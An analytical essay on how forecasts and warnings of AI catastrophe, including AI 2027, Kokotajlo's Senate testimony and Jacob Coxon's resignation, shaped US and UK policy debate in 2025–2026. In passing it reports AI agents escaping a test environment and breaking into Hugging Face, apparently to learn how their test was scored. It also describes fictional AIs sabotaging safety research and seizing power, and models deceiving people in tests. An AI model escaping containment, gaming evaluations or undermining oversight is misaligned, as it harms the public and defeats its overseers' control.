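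The other method starts with RE-Bench, a test made up of AI research tasks. It estimates when AI systems will reach the top of the test, then adds time for each remaining gap between the test and real work, such as handling very large codebases. Lifland, Jurkovic and a group of professional forecasters then adjusted the results for factors the forecasting models left out.

| Forecaster (April 2025) | Time-horizon method, median | RE-Bench method, median | Overall median | Overall 80% range |
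|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Professional forecasters | none | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Nobody's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2027, and superintelligence would come later still.

### Two endings

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. China steals its best model, and OpenBrain's AIs then begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. An employee leaks a memo to the New York Times about signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and executives must vote on whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind.

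The scenario then has two endings. If the committee votes to race, the AIs build successors that share their own goals, gradually take charge of companies and governments, and in 2030 kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and its AIs turn out to be aligned, though a few people may end up with enormous power.

The authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland gave several reasons for writing a second ending, including a worry that a single one would make the team look more confident than it was. The team also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took more than two or three months of delay, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The hopeful ending therefore relies on luck, as Lifland acknowledged.

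The authors tried to describe what they thought most likely on the main points, such as misalignment and government involvement, but accepted that most of the details would be wrong. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, as in the race ending, below 50%, and recalls that many of his co-authors were close to 50%. The AI Futures Project starts its role-playing exercise in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". By that standard, the self-improvement, the committee vote and both endings are much weaker guesses than the events before them.

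### Press, podcasts and Vance

Alexander announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He introduced Kokotajlo by describing Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, which predicted the next five years of AI. Alexander wrote that "He got it all right", then listed some things Kokotajlo had got wrong. The two discussed the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April, according to FutureSearch (2025), the forecasting company that worked on the timelines.

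The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), carries the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", which leaves out Alexander's "maybe 2028". Lifland told AXRP that the title "AI 2027" had made people focus on the date more than the team expected. The scenario also followed another widely read essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which had pointed to AGI by 2027.

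AI 2027 uses a year earlier than its authors' medians because 2027 was close to their mode, the single most likely year. To see how the mode and median can differ, suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and a title that names only the most likely year omits the 82% chance that the milestone will not arrive then.

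Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome a few days after the Kokotajlo interview appeared. According to Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), a summary of the episode dated 21 May, they discussed immigration, trade and Vance's Catholicism as well as AI. Vance said he had read the paper but had not listened to the podcast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans under the power of Chinese AI.

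Vance brought up the scenario himself, which is excellent evidence of exposure. It is weaker evidence of attribution, because he did not credit the scenario with changing his mind about anything, and there is no sign of adoption. Some of the scenario's supporters still considered it a success that a vice president had treated loss of control as a serious possibility and had not ruled out a pause. Critics replied that a pause will always be rejected if the alternative is beating China.

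Both have a point, but the critics' argument fits the story itself uncomfortably well. Vance accepted the danger but balked at the remedy because of worry about China, as the committee does in the race ending. American officials had this worry long before AI 2027, so Vance did not get it from the scenario. But AI 2027 gave him little reason to drop it, since it failed to make a long pause believable.

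The role-playing exercises reached less powerful people but took up much more of their time. The project has run more than 30 four-hour sessions, and participants have included congressional staffers. A staffer who plays a government in an AI crisis probably absorbs more than one who reads a headline. The project has not said which offices the staffers came from, so outsiders cannot trace what they did afterwards.

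### Criticism and revised dates

The best-known technical critique, by a writer who uses the name titotal, focused on the timelines model, particularly its superexponential curve, whose built-in end point strongly influences the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that he had changed the model in response. He also credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with finding problems earlier. Lifland rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value.

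He defends the curve by arguing that an AI better than people at everything could do tasks of any length, so the trend must eventually shoot upwards. He also thinks it takes fewer new skills to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute ones. This is a good argument that the trend will bend at some point, but it does not show whether that will happen in 2027 or 2047. Lifland called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations.

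The professional forecasters disagreed with him about how much progress would still be needed after an AI mastered RE-Bench, where the tasks take a skilled person about eight hours. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* argues that such an AI could still be very far from doing all the coding at an AI company. The professionals allowed about 18 months, at the 2024 rate of progress, for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback, such as tests that show whether code runs. Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three. Adding up the medians for all the remaining gaps gives very roughly 75 months for the professionals, 42 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic.

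The authors also admitted two mistakes. A bug in the code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder and moved the model's median by about nine months. They also agreed with titotal that a graph they had shared did not match a typical run of the model.

The forecast dates then moved, mostly later at first. In May 2025 Lifland pushed both of his model medians back by two years. In December the team replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

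Newspapers reported this as a revised prophecy, with one Guardian headline reading "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied it was once confident about 2027. Several outlets had compared the old mode with the new model's output, and some had mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's views. The team accepted that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode prominently enough.

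Kokotajlo's forecasts changed much more before he became famous than after AI 2027. According to the same post, his median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 by early 2020, and by the end of 2020 he put a 50% chance on reaching a "point of no return" by 2030.

The forecasts then began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project again reported slightly shorter timelines. It had added two ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one on company revenue, and both gave similar answers to the task-length method. The forecasters acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen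 inputs that confirmed their views.

### How the early predictions scored

Unlike most warnings about AGI, AI 2027 contained many predictions that anyone could check within a year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The prediction for OpenAI's revenue was more accurate, at $18 billion a year compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. The task lengths that METR measures grew almost exactly as fast as in a corrected run of the model, but only two-thirds as fast as in the faulty graph. The story gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real race was much closer.

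By summer 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The authors thought their account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had held up very well. Their section on mid-2026 did worse. In it, China's government merged its companies' AI projects and made computing power a top priority, which did not seem to have happened. Their forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion was their biggest miss, at least on the survey they had chosen.

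The authors graded their own predictions, and the overall figure depends on how they average the results. Averaging the individual 2025 predictions instead of the categories raises it from 65% to 75%. Outsiders could check the raw numbers, and some did. A commenter quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* noted that AI systems had reached 60% on a test of basic computer use in August 2025, compared with 65% in the story. The predictions tested so far were accurate enough that an official would have been wrong to dismiss the authors as fantasists. But they cover the easier part of the story, since none of the predictions about self-improving AI or its motives has reached its predicted date.

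### Fifty per cent by the end of 2028

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, at a hearing prompted by OpenAI agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. His five-minute talk, published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), did not mention AI 2027. He told senators that companies were trying to automate the whole process of AI research and that this could happen "any year now". His guess was "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

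The forecast gives a 50% chance of automated research by the end of 2028, 27 months after the hearing, and so a 50% chance that it will not happen by then. If the chance were the same every month, it would be about 2.5% a month, or roughly one in four over a year. A law that took a year to come into force would then be too late about a quarter of the time. A senator who treats 2028 as a deadline therefore misunderstands the forecast, because the danger could come well before then or still not have come when the year ends. In that second case, opponents could say in 2029 that the prediction had failed, though one 50% forecast that does not come true is very little evidence by itself.

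News coverage can easily turn a date into a deadline. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) was about a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, rather than Kokotajlo's forecast. Its headline continued "Lawmakers Demand Congress Act Before It's Too Late". The headline keeps the word "could", but readers cannot tell from it whether the risk is 5% or 50%, and it presents 2030 as the year by which politicians must have acted.

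Kokotajlo's date is also for one particular milestone. In his account, the automation of AI research would come before AGI, and superintelligence would come after it. The AI Futures Project had decided that summer that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Kokotajlo did not say in his spoken testimony whether the 50% rested on the same assumption. If it did, a senator asking what would happen under a strict new law would need a different number.

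### The two recommendations

Kokotajlo asked Congress for much more transparency from AI companies. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI gave it only six days on site and did not let it look into the other incidents. He also asked the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the rest to improve products, do safety research and lower prices.

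The argument for transparency hardly depends on the predicted dates for AGI. The incidents had already happened, and Congress would have reason to want a full account of them even if AGI were 50 years away. Other witnesses supported related measures without relying on a date. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called for independent evaluations throughout a model's development.

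The compute proposal depends much more on the dates. Its main purpose is to delay automated research, which matters a great deal if that research would otherwise arrive in 2028 and much less if it would arrive in 2050. In the later case, the cut would hold back ordinary research for decades to delay a distant event. The argument would remain mostly intact if automated research arrived two or three years later than forecast, which is about the size of the revisions already made to AI 2027's forecast. The proposal also assumes that handing AI research to AIs is dangerous, which no date can establish. Cheaper products would be welcome at any time, but the companies evidently think research is a better use of their chips.

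Senators also raised Vance's objection to the proposal. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not set similar limits. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents run wild. Kokotajlo had proposed a large cut in one use of computing power, which is less than a full pause, but the senators' worry applies to any measure that slows only American companies. By then the AI Futures Project had published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Before it came out, Lifland told AXRP that it would show the American government acting as the authors hoped and describe what international coordination should look like.

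The hearing is clear evidence that the scenario reached senators, but there is little sign that the testimony changed what they wanted. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced his bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design the day before Kokotajlo spoke. Ashley Moody, a Republican, asked the witnesses about transparency and sharing information on incidents, so the recommendation on transparency, which depends least on a forecast, may have a better chance of becoming law.

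## Open letters, resignations and insider warnings

Kokotajlo spoke to the Senate roughly 18 months after he published a long scenario supported by five forecasts. Other researchers have gotten politicians' attention within days with only a sentence or two.

The credibility of a short warning depends on the standing of the person who gives it. A legislator who cannot judge an argument about superintelligence can still ask whether the speaker knows the field and gains anything by speaking. An executive who calls a product dangerous may be advertising its power, but a researcher who gives up money to issue the same warning probably means it. Officials then repeat the claim as the view of "experts", often without naming them or saying how likely they thought the danger was.

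### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter in which it called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed. No major company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

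The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement followed in May. It asked only for agreement that the risk of extinction deserved priority, not for a pause, so the heads of the leading AI companies could sign it without changing anything they did. Because it was so short, officials could also add their own interpretations. Guterres attributed the signatories' view to scientists in general, leaving out two disputes that Fisher and Severini identify. Experts disagree about whether AGI would threaten humanity or benefit it, and about whether AI is heading towards AGI at all.

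A list of signatures is bad evidence of consensus, because people who disagree do not sign. Several hundred eminent names show that a worry is respectable, but to judge how widely it is shared, an official would also need to know how many eminent people declined to sign.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By September 2026, the people issuing warnings could point to real incidents. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face. METR found in its August investigation that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

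Anthropic made a similar announcement. PBS reported that the two companies disclosed about a week apart that their models had got into real computer systems without permission. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call the heads of the largest AI companies to public hearings (Casar, Ramirez et al., 2026). They pointed out that Anthropic had failed to notice its three incidents for months, and called the attacks a possible "canary in the coal mine".

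Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In other parts of the thread, quoted by Calcalist, he wrote that senior people sound calmer in public than in private, that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race". Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the first post had more than 150 million views within two days.

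Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what his colleagues believed, and two of them responded almost immediately. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Fortune (2026) reports that he gave a personal estimate of "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that he considered current models low-risk. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

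### What a costly warning proves

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This is a strong answer, at least in his case, to the suspicion that people warn of doom to promote AI, but it doesn't rule out that motive for the companies. A week later, Wimbish and Dayen argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) that the AI companies' finances, and not safety, could be the real reason their leaders wanted to slow down.

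Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. His work on pretraining gave him a close view of how fast models improve and what his colleagues say informally. It gave him less insight into whether a superintelligent system would turn against people, a question closer to Hubinger's job. Hubinger's agreement is therefore stronger evidence on that question, though he gave up much less by speaking. All three men worked at the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

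Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many similar ones had not. The lost shares probably helped, as did the colleagues who backed Coxon under their own names. But the summer's incidents may have mattered most, because by September 2026 newspapers had described several cases of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, which readers in 2023 had to imagine. Campaign groups such as ControlAI had already been talking to lawmakers about superintelligence, and the coming midterm elections gave Coxon something close to a policy window.

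Forlini complained that Coxon never explained what anyone should do about the danger. The criticism is fair, but the omission may have helped the warning in Congress, because members could agree with Coxon without accepting a new proposal and then use the warning to support proposals they already had.

### What happened to the odds

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all used the word "could". Headline writers mostly kept it or a similar word and did not go as far as "will", but they made the danger sound more definite in other ways. Examples are Italiano's *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears* (2026), the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026), and Hale's *Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping* (2026), which quotes someone else's remark.

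| Speaker or headline | Wording | Odds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "could kill us all" | none | end of the decade |
| Hubinger | "could kill all humans" | more than 10% | next decade |
| Marks | "could cause human extinction" | none | next few years |
| Italiano | "Can 'Kill Us All'" | none | 2030 |
| Hindustan Times | "the AI Doomsday Threat" | none | none |
| Hale | "the monster is escaping" | none | now |

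"Can" suggests that AI already has the power, while "could" leaves the outcome open. "The AI Doomsday Threat" assumes the threat exists. None of the three headlines includes Hubinger's estimate, the only number anyone had offered. Wimbish and Dayen, who were criticising the panic, reported the 10% but not the decade it covered.

The time limit matters because Hubinger and Coxon were talking about different periods. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030. This is only an illustration, since Hubinger said "greater than" 10% and may not think the risk is spread evenly. But a reader who combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's odds could end up with more than twice the risk that Hubinger's estimate implies.

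Journalists were only partly responsible for this. Coxon's famous sentence gave no probability to begin with, and "could" covers everything from a 1% chance to a 60% one. A legislator might respond to the smaller risk by requiring testing and to the larger one by stopping development altogether.

### Congress before the recess

By 11 September, three days after the post, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could use. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had introduced it with him, wanted Congress to move prudently because "we need AI to flourish".

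Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, a panel that Congress would set up for that one subject, outside its permanent committees. Lieu had pitched the same idea privately to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked the idea because the new panel might take work from committees they already sat on, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance of happening.

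A senior Democrat, the ranking member (the minority party's leader) on a committee, said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." In the member's experience, people who came with "extreme predictions like that" usually damaged their own credibility. A warning that moves one office to act may therefore make another less willing to listen to the forecaster. The member still supported a select committee, because it would spare their own staff from having to learn about AI.

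Party leaders responded more slowly, and those with the power to schedule votes did little. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on 13 September that lawmakers must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Two days later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pushing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 16 September, 107 House Democrats, roughly half of them, asked Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). The only related bill he had planned for the House floor that week dealt with data centres.

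The number of House Democrats writing to Johnson grew from 19 in August to 107 in September. Coxon's post very likely led more members to speak up, but other factors could also explain the increase. The letters contained different requests, and between them OpenAI released a new model, the Wall Street Journal reported an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. An election was also approaching, and Democrats could blame Republicans for leaving town. It is much more doubtful that Coxon changed what Congress did, because it did almost nothing before the recess.

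### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the most ambitious proposal, legislation to ban artificial superintelligence, on 3 September, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. Coxon resigned five days later, so his resignation cannot have prompted the plan, though some coverage presented it as part of the reaction to him.

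Sanders based his case on admissions by industry insiders. He wrote that if the companies' leaders "acknowledge that they are losing control of their extremely dangerous technology", society should not let them continue. The inference is reasonable if the leaders have said so. But a company that admits it failed to contain some test agents, or has no plan for aligning a future system, is admitting something narrower than losing control of its technology.

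Sanders and Casar presented the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The State Department would also work towards an international ban.

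The bill's scope is less clear than its title. In a post on X, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", operating beyond human control. Cappelletti wrote of a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, sets a much lower bar. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

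That is close to an ordinary definition of AGI. On the day the two men announced the plan, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). If he was right, the ban on a future danger would also cover a product already on sale. The sponsors may want that, or a court might read the words more narrowly. But a legislator who supports the bill because of Sanders's post would be voting for a broader ban than the post described.

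The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Drafters can test for such abilities, so they are a better basis for a law than "smarter than any human". However, current models have already deceived people in some tests, so the ban's scope would depend on how much deception the regulator would tolerate.

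Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Other campaigners were more cautious, including Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had almost no chance of passing a Republican Congress, and President Trump opposed far milder controls.

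### Since the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the contenders for majority leader, to ask what each would do about AI. He told them that "AI experts are warning" of a growing risk of "a catastrophic incident" in the short term (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026).

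Like Guterres three years earlier, Hickenlooper named no expert and gave no odds. His warning was milder than its likely sources, since "a catastrophic incident" could mean a blackout, while Coxon had been writing about extinction. He wanted independent testing of AI systems, and asked colleagues to consider a select committee and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human direction. He discussed these alongside job losses, energy bills and farmers' water supplies.

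The select committee has spread further than any other September idea. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan one in the Senate on 29 September (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After Hickenlooper's letter, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to act. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, preferred a joint committee of both chambers with a more specific purpose. It based its argument, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, on the danger of automated AI research and development.

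A select committee is easier to agree on than a ban, because a member who fears extinction and the ranking member who thought Coxon was wrong can both vote for it. It could also delay harder decisions, because select committees usually investigate and leave writing laws to the permanent committees.

Support for a pause has spread beyond its original sponsors. On 7 December, Popli (2026) reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat outside the party's progressive wing, wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI models and on data centre construction. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that members of Congress had also formed a bipartisan caucus on AI, and cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

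By early December, Congress had enacted no pause, ban or kill switch. To enact one, the new majority will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have objected since 2023 that warnings like Coxon's draw attention away from the damage AI already does. Müller and Spielkamp make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but object to the longtermist reasoning that even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today. They add that the 1% comes from a poll of personal opinions and is not a measured frequency. They also suspect that companies find the subject convenient, because research on superintelligence lets them look responsible without threatening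 their profits.

The objection to longtermism is strong against anyone who sets priorities that way. It has less force against Coxon, whose argument rested on the danger to people alive now. The claim about convenience has looked weaker since September 2026, when Sam Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing, citing "everything happening with safety". A pause on advanced development would also be extremely expensive for AI companies.

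Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the distraction charge as a formal argument and tested its premises. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
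- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They found the causal claims weakest. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives already had money and access, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down risks. Politicians also kept working on present harms. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses.

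Swoboda and colleagues also reject the idea that attention is a fixed quantity, because rules on current systems may reduce later dangers as well. They concede some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which one worried about extinction could consider useless. They judge the charge "largely unsupported".

Their analysis of causes is convincing, but it relies on examples from 2023 and 2024 and includes no systematic count. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The Newsom example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a veto doesn't show how many hours legislators had spent on the bill instead of on other work.

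The best evidence about public opinion comes from experiments. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. The experiments had a total of 10,800 participants, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its current effects on society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

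A few headlines in a survey are weak exposure compared with a post that 150 million people may have seen, but polling from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year before. Warnings of extinction became much more prominent over the same period, but they evidently did not stop people from worrying about power plants and water.

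These experiments cannot test the critics' stronger argument, that a legislature has limited hearings, staff and floor time, although voters can worry about two things at once. The ranking member who wanted a select committee gave this reason, saying it "would be a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI. If that committee spends its first year on recursive self-improvement, a bill on biased hiring software may have to wait, however many voters care about it.

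Events since July partly support the critics. In September the House planned floor time for data centres, a present concern, so warnings of extinction did not crowd them out that week. In their letters, Casar and Hickenlooper each raised jobs as well as catastrophe, but neither mentioned discrimination or surveillance, the harms that critics such as DAIR talk about most. The present harms that have gained political attention alongside extinction are those that raise voters' bills or threaten their jobs.

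Oversight plans for the new Congress are broader. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised, in categories that include surveillance, privacy and data centres as well as AI companies. Its latest entry on 24 November concerned Nvidia, whose chief executive had just returned to the job after a scandal. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation". Ordinary scandals like this may compete with both extinction and bias for investigators' time. Settling the dispute would require counting hearings, staff and committee votes by subject before and after September 2026, and comparing them with a field such as privacy that had no figure like Coxon.

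## Campaigners who brief lawmakers and draft bills

Coxon's warning reached Congress through a post that millions of people saw. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, warns lawmakers in private meetings and then asks them to act. Its British campaign is the best-documented example of this approach because the group's staff have published their figures and allies have compared them with other campaigns' results.

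### From first contact to signature

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 first briefings she gave for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. In all but 14, she spoke to the lawmakers themselves, not only their staff. About 42% were with MPs, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

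The group began with no contacts in Parliament, so its staff approached lawmakers without introductions. Usually two staff members attend each meeting, where they explain the danger and ask the lawmaker to sign a statement with fixed wording. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly, and later to propose amendments and bills. García Martínez learned to mention these next steps early after one parliamentarian interrupted her and complained, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

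The first few signatures were the hardest to get. After about ten, the number grew steadily, and after 40 to 50 it grew faster, because supporters introduced their colleagues and new lawmakers saw names they trusted.

An assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It put the conversion rate at about 48.5% among lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when briefed.

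Briefings cannot account for all 125 signatures. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then, including some follow-ups. Even if all had been first briefings, a 48.5% success rate would have produced only about 80 signatures. At least a third of the signatories must have signed some other way, such as by email or before a meeting began.

By its published totals, ControlAI gained about seven supporters a month from September 2024 until it passed 100 in December 2025, then about five a month until early May. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may have been true of speeches and articles but wasn't true of signatures. Signatures may have slowed because the group had run out of easy recruits, or because its staff were spending more of their time on legislation.

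### What the signatories signed

The statement's signatories first report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They then praise specialised AI for its help with science and public services, but say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

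The opening words come from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement but omit its comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. They are accurate, but they also omit that other experts disagree. The listed groups overlap, since Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is a Nobel laureate, a scientist and a chief executive.

Early on, ControlAI showed the text to several MPs and staffers, who all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez kept the word because leading experts describe the risk that way, and concluded from the later signatures that campaigners should not give up a core message because a handful of people dislike it. That is sensible advice, but signatories only had to agree that eminent people have talked about extinction, which anyone can confirm. The MPs and staffers may have been right about a more direct statement, such as "I believe AI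 could cause human extinction", which might have attracted far fewer names.

The sentence about superintelligence is bolder, because signatories assert it themselves and it contains no "could" or "might". It also gives no definition, probability or date. Journalists then supplied some of these details. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, introduced the campaign to Fortune's readers by discussing AGI, which he said "could be as little as three years away", and then treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. This made lawmakers who had signed an undated statement seem worried about a particular forecast.

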